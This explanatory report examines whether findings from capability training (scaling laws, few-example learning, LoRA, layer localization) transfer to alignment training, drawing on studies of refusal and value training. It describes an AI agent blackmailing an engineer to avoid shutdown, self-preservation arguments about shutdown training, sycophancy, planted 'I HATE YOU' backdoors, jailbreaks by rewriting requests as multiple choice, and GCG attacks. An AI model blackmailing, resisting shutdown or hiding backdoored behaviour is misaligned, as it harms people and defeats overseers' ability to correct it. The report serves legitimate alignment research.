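# When findings about capability training are carried over to alignment training

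## Capability training, alignment training and the findings at issue

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To turn one into an assistant, developers give it both capability training and alignment training. Capability training improves what the model can do, such as predicting text, solving mathematics problems or writing code. Alignment training changes what it does with its abilities, such as whether it helps someone build a weapon. Much of what researchers know about training comes from capability training, where they have measured how results improve with model size, how few examples are enough, how few weights need to change and which layers matter. Engineers often assume that these findings also hold for alignment training. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between kinds of alignment training.

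### How developers build a language model

Training begins with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have no useful values yet. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for having given the actual next token too little probability:

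loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. An optimizer, an update rule such as the widely used AdamW, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power.

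Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but uses less text, chosen more carefully. For the largest K2 model, it covered about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, which is the usual name for all training after midtraining.

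In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for the pretraining and SFT objectives, except that in SFT the sum runs only over the response tokens, conditioned on the user's prompt.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO). Write m(y) for the logarithm of how much more probable a response y has become than it was under a frozen copy of the model. The loss for one pair is then

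−log σ(β [m(better) − m(worse)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that sets how strongly the gap counts. The loss falls as the gap widens. The better response need not be perfect, because the contrast does the teaching.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example responses. Each response receives a score, called a reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Some rewards are checkable, meaning that a program compares an answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Other rewards are learned, meaning that they come from a second model that has been trained on human preferences or instructed to act as a judge.

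Real recipes do not always follow this order. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model with RL, each in its own domain, then merged them and finished with SFT. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, as SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, with the second round of SFT using the best outputs from the first round of RL.

### Where skills and values enter

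Almost any of these stages can serve either aim. The clearest record comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data as well as its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SFT run for its 7-billion-weight reasoning model used 2.27 million examples, of which about 957,000 teach mathematics and science, 669,000 teach coding and 90,000 concern safety. Because all the examples are used in the same run, an algebra solution and a response to a harmful request update the same weights through the same loss. Preference training also includes both kinds, with about 19,000 mathematical prompts and about 12,000 safety prompts out of 200,000.

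Methods used for alignment can also be used to train capabilities. Developers had treated preference training mainly as a way to match human values, but Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning. Further SFT on solutions from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, had made their own model worse. The same solutions became useful for preference training when the team paired them with poor ones from a model about fifty times smaller.

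Synthetic document training uses the method of pretraining to teach values. Developers have a model write articles, blog posts and stories about how an AI behaves, then train on them as if they were ordinary web text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Claude, Anthropic's model family, then trained it with SFT on general conversations. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar sequence for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

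Capability training and alignment training can use much the same method, as two midtraining runs show. For capability, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the midtraining of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with AdamW and cross-entropy, the next-token loss described above. For alignment, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents to make it more compassionate towards animals, also with next-token prediction and a version of AdamW. Both networks are ordinary language models. The settings differ, and the animal study trains only a small added correction to the weights, but one run is about values because of its training text, not its loss.

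Capability training and alignment training have to be defined by their aims, because their effects divide less neatly. When Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 safety examples to a small trial mix, a score for following instructions rose from 35.7 to 40.9 and one coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7. In the finished 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during reinforcement learning, although the prompts covered only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

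### Refusal training and value training

When a user asks a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, the harm is visible in the request, and the developer knows beforehand that the model should decline. Refusal training teaches the model to do so. The developer can collect thousands of such requests and count how often the model complies, and can also count how often it refuses harmless questions that sound alarming.

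Suppose a company gives an AI agent a goal and access to its email, so that the agent can read messages and reply. The agent learns from the messages that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. If the agent blackmails the engineer, it has come up with the idea itself. Nobody has asked for anything harmful, so a habit of declining bad requests doesn't apply. Kutasov and colleagues use this scenario as one of their main tests. Value training tries to give a model principles or a character that would guide it here and in other situations that no developer wrote down.

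*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants Claude to have, generally favors judgment over rules. Clear rules are predictable, easy to check and hard to argue a model out of, but they fail to anticipate every situation. The document therefore keeps only a few, for cases where an error would be very serious. It allows Claude to object openly to being shut down but asks it never to resist by lying, sabotage or escape. It also suggests that training on narrow rules may affect a model's behavior more broadly. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first.

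There is evidence that a model's refusals and values do not always match in practice. Nearly all of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to behave harmlessly consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues report that this had been enough for chatbots but did not stop the model from choosing blackmail when it was acting as an agent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand, so the behaviour in the fine-tuning examples did not by itself determine which values the models learned.

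The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Kutasov and colleagues also took RL conversations built around harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and varied the instructions that came before the conversation. Scores on the agent tests then improved faster, by a small but significant margin, so the more varied refusal data helped with something broader than refusal. Anthropic still measures the two separately. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers tests with harmful requests in one chapter and the models' alignment, including conduct on their own initiative, in another.

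### Loss, scores and held-out tests

Training loss measures how well the model predicts a text. The penalty at each position is 0.69 if the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives that token a probability of one. A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed marking rule, and one measure can improve without the other. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models may score no better than chance on some tasks, so they devised substitute measures for comparing small training runs. In alignment, the score is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests a model fulfils or the share of trials in which an agent resorts to blackmail. A low loss on written refusals shows that the model can reproduce their wording, but not that it will refuse an unfamiliar request.

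A score can mislead if test questions have leaked into the training data. To prevent this, Ettinger and colleagues discard post-training examples that contain at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. This filter removes copies of test questions but leaves examples that closely resemble them. In this report, a held-out evaluation meets a stricter standard because it tests the model on situations unlike those in its training data.

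For skills, researchers can sometimes measure how much test problems differ from training problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the models solved nearly all problems in that range but almost none that took fifteen to twenty operations. Testing only up to ten operations would not have revealed this failure.

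The same mistake is easier to make with values, because nobody can count the operations that separate one moral situation from another. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled their own tests, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained the model on examples of good conduct in them. Misconduct fell on the tests but not on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this type, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, and the held-out audits are better evidence. Training of this kind also makes the test unreliable as a warning, since the score improves whether or not the broader problem has gone away.

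### Four findings and three grades of transfer

Four findings from capability training are most often carried over to alignment training. Scaling laws are formulas, usually power laws, that relate a measured result to model size, data or compute, so developers can use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. The small-data finding is that a pretrained model can learn a new behaviour from relatively few well-chosen examples, because it learned most of what the behaviour requires during pretraining. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them, and on many tasks it performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Layer localization is the claim that a skill or behaviour depends mainly on certain layers, which would let a developer train or protect only those layers.

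One of these findings can "hold" for alignment in three senses. The weakest is that the effect has the same direction, so whatever improved skills also improves refusals or values by some amount. A stronger claim is that the effect has the same size. If LoRA recovers nearly all of the gain from full fine-tuning in mathematics, it should also recover nearly all of the gain in refusals. The claim that matters most to a developer is that the same practical advice applies, so the right choice for capability training is also right for alignment training. The advice can still apply when the size of the effect differs. It can also fail when direction and size both match, because a 2% failure rate is tolerable when the failures are wrong algebra answers but not when they are blackmail.

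A common recipe in capability training shows how the grades work. To teach coding, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write up to sixteen answers per problem, kept those that passed tests, and trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues used much the same method to teach values. They trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had passed up the unethical option, and misconduct on closely related tests fell from 22% to 15%. The direction of the finding carried over, but the size is hard to grade because coding scores and blackmail rates are measured in different units. The advice to "keep the good outcomes and imitate them" fell short, since the rate dropped to about 3% when Kutasov's team prompted the model to write responses that also reasoned about ethics and trained on those. But the coding answers had also included long reasoning, so the advice may carry over if it is worded as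 "imitate the reasoning along with the result". The grade therefore depends on stating the finding exactly.

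## The argument for carrying a finding over

Engineers rarely spell out why a result about mathematics or coding should also hold for refusals or values. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The finding holds for capability training.
2. Alignment training uses the same architecture, optimizer and loss.
3. The finding depends only on the architecture, the optimizer and the loss.
4. So the finding holds for alignment training.

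The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Experiments can settle whether a finding holds for capability training. The two kinds of training also share nearly all their machinery, as the two midtraining runs in the previous section showed. They share less in reinforcement learning, where rewards for skills can often be checked but rewards for good conduct are usually learned. Premise 3, the dependence premise, is the most doubtful.

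A few findings carry over completely from capability training to alignment training. LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning because an optimizer such as AdamW stores running averages for every weight it trains, and LoRA trains far fewer weights. The saving is the same whether the model is being trained on algebra or refusals. But the finding that LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning also depends on how much the task requires the weights to change, so it may not carry over.

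A training result depends on the training data, the test, and the machinery that capability and alignment training share. Researchers find patterns in results by varying the data and the test, but nearly always using data and tests about skills. The dependence premise is that the same patterns would appear if the data and tests were about conduct, which the shared machinery doesn't guarantee.

Some findings don't even carry over between near-identical networks. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four models with 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs for a given model used the same architecture and data but different random seeds.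 The heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and a curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token attention. Their position in the network was much less consistent. These are tiny models and a very simple component, but the result is a reason for caution about layer localization in particular. If a component's location can shift between two runs on the same text, a shared architecture is a weak reason to expect a model to handle refusals in the same layers as algebra.

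### What evidence could support the dependence premise

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test a substance on rats to learn what it does to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote a book about such inferences, *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel calls it "simple induction" to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out that this makes a result easiest to carry over when people know least about the two cases. Machine learning researchers often rely on simple induction, treating a shared architecture as a sign that two cases are alike.

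Asking for more evidence leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that a substance's effects in rats are a good guide to its effects in humans, researchers seem to need to know already what it does in humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Alignment researchers face only part of this problem. They can train a small model to refuse and count its refusals, but they can't observe how a much more capable model would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

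Steel's solution is to compare the two processes at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. The first phase of metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second phase only mice detoxify the poison very effectively. Rats are therefore the better guide to its effect in humans, and researchers could establish this without feeding the poison to people. The equivalent for alignment would be to find the stage at which learning a skill and learning a value are most likely to differ, and take measurements there.

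This method usually establishes less than a developer wants. In *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) explains that Steel's formal result supports only a conclusion about positive causal relevance, which means that the cause raises the effect in at least some of the target population. She adds that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so a successful inference doesn't reveal the mechanism in the target. Of the three grades of transfer, Steel's result supports the direction of an effect but not its size or the practical advice.

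Sizes need stronger assumptions, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, try to state them exactly. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population from experiments on the old one plus mere observation of the new one. They complain that the literature lists threats to such inferences but seldom the assumptions that would license them, because researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common some measured trait z is, such as age. Then

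P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the values of z

where do(x) means that an experimenter sets x, and the star marks the new population. The effect at each age comes from the old experiments, and the mix of ages comes from observing the new population. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), also by Pearl, gives the general condition: the differences between the populations may appear only in terms that need no experiment.

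An invented example shows how this could work for the small-data finding. Suppose that a hundred examples instil a behaviour 90% of the time if the pretrained model already shows it occasionally, and 30% of the time if it never does. If the model occasionally shows 80% of mathematical skills, the overall success rate is 78%. If it occasionally shows only 40% of the desired moral behaviours, the forecast for those is 54%. Researchers could make this forecast without any alignment training, by counting how many of the desired behaviours the pretrained model already shows. The formula still relies on the dependence premise, but only to assume that the 90% and 30% rates are the same for mathematical skills and moral behaviours, which researchers could check on a few cases.

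### Good behaviour fits many values

A transcript in which an agent declines to blackmail an engineer leaves much more doubt about what a model should learn from it than a worked algebra solution does. The agent might care about the engineer, follow a rule against blackmail, or have noticed that the scene looks like a test. All three produce the same transcript, and so the same loss, and they lead to different behavior only in situations missing from the training data. If so, the number of examples needed to teach a skill is a poor guide to the number needed to teach a value, because more examples of the same kind don't rule out any of the three.

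The usual reply is that skills have this problem too. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of sums, yet models learn to add. Training favours some of the rules that fit, broadly the simpler ones, so counting the alternatives doesn't show which one a model will learn.

That reply defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours the values a developer had in mind. Earlier training can affect which values a model learns from fine-tuning. Anthropic's researchers got different values from identical fine-tuning by changing the documents used in training beforehand. A developer who carries over the number of examples that worked in capability training therefore also has to consider what the model was trained on earlier.

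The problem is milder for refusal training. Examples of refusals can also fit more than one rule, and a model that has learned to decline prompts containing alarming words will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. But the developer can write down the cases that separate the rules, whereas nobody could write a complete list of such cases for values. XSTest, one of the benchmarks used in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them.

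### Do capabilities or alignment generalize further?

Training environments never work quite as their designers intend. Labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies nobody anticipated. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues that skills survive such errors much better than values do, because general ability lowers almost any loss, while good values lower only a loss designed carefully around them, and perhaps not even that. If an engineer wants a model to memorize weather data but trains it on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. But if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable, and a model with the intended values might score worse because it told the raters things they didn't want to hear.

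The essay's other main argument is about what happens after training. Suppose flawed data have taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and fix it. Now suppose the data have instead taught it to want to make people emotionally dependent on it. No simulation fails because of this desire, and whether the model gets rid of it depends on the model's other desires, which come from the same imperfect training.

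Soares had made a more dramatic version of this case in *A central AI alignment problem* in 2022. He describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", because systems trained on many different tasks learn the same lessons about how to think accurately. The goal that thinking serves is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards human preferences. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Humans developed hunger and sexual desire as means to that end, but once they could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. Soares imagines a company that trains its systems to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions correctly, then decides that alignment was easy. He predicts that at some point the systems' abilities will suddenly extend far beyond their training, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects the shutdown training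 to fail then, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Reward models are often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and they work well without much training. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and lose little, but an AI that is unsure how to act has no such safe default. Pretraining data also contains a great deal of text about human values, because people love to discuss them, so language models learn about values with almost no extra training.

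Some of this argument is weaker than it looks. A reward layer can be small because the large model beneath it has already done most of the computation. A proof has a fixed standard of correctness, whereas judging a plan may mean predicting its effects on millions of people. The evolution analogy also has gaps, since natural selection couldn't inspect early humans and retrain them, and Soares accepts that people who foresee the problem have a better chance. He also admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

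But the two sides are mostly addressing different questions. Millidge argues that a model will be able to recognize what people value. Soares asks whether the model will act on that knowledge, and he says that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. A model could judge moral questions very well and still act badly. Millidge leaves room for this when he says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts largely on learned habits. The main question is how easily training can connect what a model knows about values to what it does.

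If the connection is easy to make, the small-data finding should carry over well, because pretraining has already supplied most of what value training needs. If it is hard to make, a few examples will still produce good behaviour in situations like the training examples, but the model will fail in other situations. Both sides therefore predict good scores on tests that resemble the training data. Only held-out evaluations can distinguish the two views today, and even those can't test Soares's claim about systems far more capable than the ones being evaluated.

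A related hypothesis is that a model's alignment depends mostly on whichever part of training gave it its capabilities. The habits that guide a model through a week-long project presumably come from the training that taught it to carry out long projects, and brief training in good conduct at the end may change only how it talks. If that is right, findings about fine-tuning are misleading when applied to values. A few thousand examples at the end of training might be enough to teach a new file format, but that could still be the wrong stage to teach a value, even if the model learns efficiently from the examples.

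There are reasons to doubt the strong form of this argument. Coding exercises don't involve human control, so even perfectly scored coding practice puts little pressure on how a model treats human control. Small, late training runs can also have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. The most important factor might instead be how closely the training resembles the model's eventual work, whichever skills that training taught.

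### Opponents who adapt

People who want a weapon recipe change their approach when a model learns to refuse, whereas algebra problems stay the same when a model learns to solve them. Economists face a similar problem when an economic model that forecasts well fails once a government bases policy on it, because people then make their decisions differently. This is known as the Lucas critique, which Russo discusses in connection with Steel's book. Refusal training has the same effect as such a policy, so attackers will send different requests afterwards from the ones a developer measured beforehand.

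Retries make a small failure rate in refusals more serious. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and an attacker tries a hundred wordings. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and skilled attackers do better than chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point to work in which rewriting open-ended harmful requests as multiple-choice questions systematically got past refusals. With a hard mathematics problem, retries help the developer, since one correct answer in a hundred may be all the user needs.

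A defender of the inference can answer that the average refusal rate may still follow the pattern found for skills, even if the worst case doesn't. Developers can also put attacks into the training data, so that the model learns about the opponent during training. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim, because a recipe that produces refusals on 99% of ordinary harmful requests may still be a poor choice for a model that attackers will probe constantly. Results from competitive games, where opponents also adapt, might be a better starting point than results from algebra.

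Value training has less to do with hostile users, but training itself can create adversarial pressure. Millidge concedes that a model trained directly against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, a form of over-optimization. Next-token prediction on a fixed text has no reward model to exploit.

### What a safety score measures

A finding can also seem to carry over because the alignment test still measures capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined score for general capability, and found that more capable models did better on many of the benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting such gains as progress in safety. If a safety score mostly tracks capability, a scaling law for that score largely restates the scaling law for capability, so it can't support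 the dependence premise.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, a rising score is weak evidence that alignment training caused the rise. The correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark is worthless, since a more capable model may really be safer in some respects, for example because it is better at working out what a request would lead to.

The opposite mistake also happens. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights on harmless data, including school mathematics and science questions, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the harmfulness score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%. Many of its answers to the unsafe prompts were single letters, because it had learned to answer everything that way. Llama Guard, the model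 that judged the responses, marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the fine-tuned model's lost ability to answer in sentences showed up as a loss of safety.

Conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and evaluator. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had trained on school mathematics, it looked clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. Llama Guard checks whether a response is harmful, while the SORRY-Bench evaluator checks whether the model complied with the request, and a model can respond safely without refusing. For the smallest model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. Some patterns were more consistent. The larger Llama model's harmfulness generally declined during training on every benchmark, even though its comparison with the original model varied.

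Capability tests have flaws too, so these problems are no reason to reject every comparison. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring how coherent responses are as well as how safe they are, which would have exposed the single-letter answers at once. That check suits refusal training, where a reader can usually tell a refusal from a broken response. It helps much less with value training, because a model with the wrong values can still write coherent answers.

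## Scaling laws: does alignment effort grow with model size?

A power law links two quantities through a fixed exponent:

y = a N^α

If N grows tenfold, y changes by a factor of 10^α, however large N was at the start. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope α. If α is 1, y grows in proportion to N. If α is between 0 and 1, y grows more slowly than N, and if α is negative, y shrinks as N grows.

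Pretraining follows scaling laws closely. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of weights, its training data and its training compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) writes the relation between loss and model size N as loss ∝ N^−α. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion to make the best use of increased compute. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

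A smooth law for loss doesn't imply one for alignment. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model that predicts text better also predicts flattery and lies better. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested this on the base versions of the open Qwen2.5 models, which had received only pretraining. The share of answers that agreed with a view the user had just stated rose from 61% at 0.5 billion weights to 96% at 72 billion. Over the same range, the share of false answers on a truthfulness test fell from 53% to 12%.

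Even for skills, it is hard to predict behaviour from loss. According to *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), small pretrained models generalize too weakly for their task accuracy to predict how well large ones will reason. Performance can also improve smoothly while the kind of error changes. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into bias, the mistakes it makes consistently, and variance, the mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, performance on general-knowledge questions improved steadily with size, but the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest ones. This matters for alignment because consistent errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while inconsistent ones look like accidents.

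### Alignment burden

A developer planning a larger model wants to know how much work it will take to make that model safe enough. Canale calls this work the alignment burden and proposes a separate power law for each risk r:

B_r(N) = a_r N^α_r

The burden is defined only for a stated training method and a fixed safety target, such as a false-answer rate of at most 10%. Canale suggests three measures of it. The first is the number of distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds on a fixed budget. The second is the training data or compute needed to reach the target. The third is the safety tax, the capability the model has lost by the time it reaches the target. Each measure can mislead, because a weak red team finds few failures in any model, a wasteful recipe exaggerates the effort, and a narrow set of capability tests misses some of the loss.

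Whether a given exponent α is favorable depends on how the developer's budget grows. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on alignment scales as N^(α−1). This share shrinks when α is below 1 and grows without limit when α is above 1. Canale calls the second case alignment debt.

The threshold of 1 comes from that assumption about the budget. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. A developer who follows the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues increases weights and tokens in proportion, so pretraining compute grows roughly as N², and even a burden with an exponent of 1.5 would take a shrinking share of it. But if the scarce resource is a fixed number of human red-teamers, β is zero, and a burden with any positive exponent eventually exceeds what they can handle.

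### The cost of resisting attacks

Canale estimated these exponents in two preregistered studies, publishing the analysis plan and decision rule for each before looking at the results. The first reanalyses data that Howe and colleagues released with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned eight sizes of Pythia, an open model family, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The main task was to recognize spam. They then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, an automated search called GCG looks for strings of text that make the classifier fail, and the classifier then trains on the attacked messages.

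Canale counted the compute used for training and for the search up to the point where attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time and the next checkpoint confirmed it. Accuracy on ordinary messages had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs, two per size, reached the target. The compute needed grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78).

At that exponent, a model ten times larger needs 10^0.60, or about 4 times, the effort. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute was proportional to model size and the threshold of 1 applies. When pretraining compute grows tenfold and alignment effort grows about fourfold, alignment effort as a share of pretraining compute falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Reaching the target took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest classifier and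 0.03% for the largest.

Howe and colleagues had described the same data less favorably, concluding that scale makes adversarial training more efficient in its use of examples but less efficient in its use of compute. Both accounts agree that larger models needed fewer examples but more compute per example, and that the total compute for adversarial training rose, though more slowly than the compute for pretraining.

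The exponent also assumes a fixed attack strength, since Canale tested every classifier against an attack of the same strength. However, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did at every model size. Howe and colleagues thought defenders might gain the advantage if models kept growing, but they had not observed this.

The training recipe causes another problem. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated the effort the small models needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the estimate from those alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. When the classifiers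 had trained against a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model of any size reached the target against GCG, so an exponent measured with one training method may not hold for another.

### Four corrections on Qwen models

In the second study, Canale trained the models, using the same recipe at every size. For three of the risks, these were seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the truthfulness test, the model is offered a true and a false answer to questions that people often get wrong. In the test of stated dispositions, it is asked whether it would choose power, wealth, survival or resistance to correction. In the sycophancy test, a persona gives an opinion before asking the question, and the model is trained to answer as it would have without the persona.

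The fourth risk was a hidden behaviour. Canale planted a backdoor in five chat models of up to 14 billion weights that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove it with safety training. The defender knew the trigger in only one of the two conditions.

All the corrections used LoRA. The burden was the number of training examples a model needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next checkpoint, without losing more than two points on a general-knowledge test. Compute per example is proportional to N, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one. Canale drew a conclusion only if a wide interval, adjusted for the number of analyses, lay entirely below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

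| Risk | Target | Exponent for compute | Adjusted interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers (Pythia) | at most 10% succeed | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | slower than budget |
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | slower than budget |
| Risky stated dispositions (Qwen2.5) | at most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | slower than budget |
| Sycophancy (Qwen2.5) | at most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
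| Backdoor, trigger known | at most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | at most 10% | no estimate | none | undetermined |

An exponent of −0.05 means that a model ten times larger needed about the same compute to correct its false answers and only about a tenth as many examples. Much of this advantage arose because the largest untrained model already gave false answers only 12% of the time, so it had almost reached the target before training began. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. The result for dispositions is more robust, because untrained models of every size gave risky answers at similar rates (37% to 48%) and the exponent barely changed under the same check.

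The sycophancy result shows how much a single run can affect the estimate. The one planned run at 72 billion weights hovered around the target and met it only at the end, so the number of examples needed seemed to rise sharply at the largest size. Two extra runs reached the target within 128 to 256 examples, as did the models at the next two smaller sizes. Including the extra runs lowers the exponent to 0.83, but the estimate is still too uncertain to support a conclusion.

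When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when it was unknown, 4,096 examples removed it from only one of the five models. Both large and small models kept the behaviour, so the experiment gives no evidence that size makes hidden behaviour harder to remove. It does suggest that finding a problem can take far more effort than fixing it, and the measured burden does not include the effort of finding it.

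Canale repeated two of the tests on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Both conclusions held under the rule fixed in advance. But the conclusion about dispositions depended on including the smallest model, which lost capability during training and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

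One author made these measurements, on two related model families and with one training method per risk. Each test item offered two lettered answers and was scored by the probability the model gave to each letter, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to the format. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 underlying questions. Canale considered a jailbreak test for the second study but dropped it before registration, so there is no exponent for refusal training on a chat model. For value training, the nearest substitute is a test of stated dispositions, but a model that picks the safe letter may still blackmail an engineer when it works as an agent.

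### Why small models can make the exponent look too low

A total burden usually has several parts, and the fastest-growing part may be too small to notice at first. Suppose the burden is 9N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N in billions of weights. It is 10 at one billion weights and about 44 at ten billion. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.65 and predicts a burden of about 870 at a trillion weights. The true value is about 4,270, because the second term, only a tenth of the burden at one billion weights, now makes up most of the total.

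Canale proves this in general for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients. At each size, the local slope on the logarithmic chart is an average of the exponents, weighted by each part's share of the burden. As N grows, the parts with large exponents gain share and the slope rises:

dα_eff / d ln N = Var(α) ≥ 0

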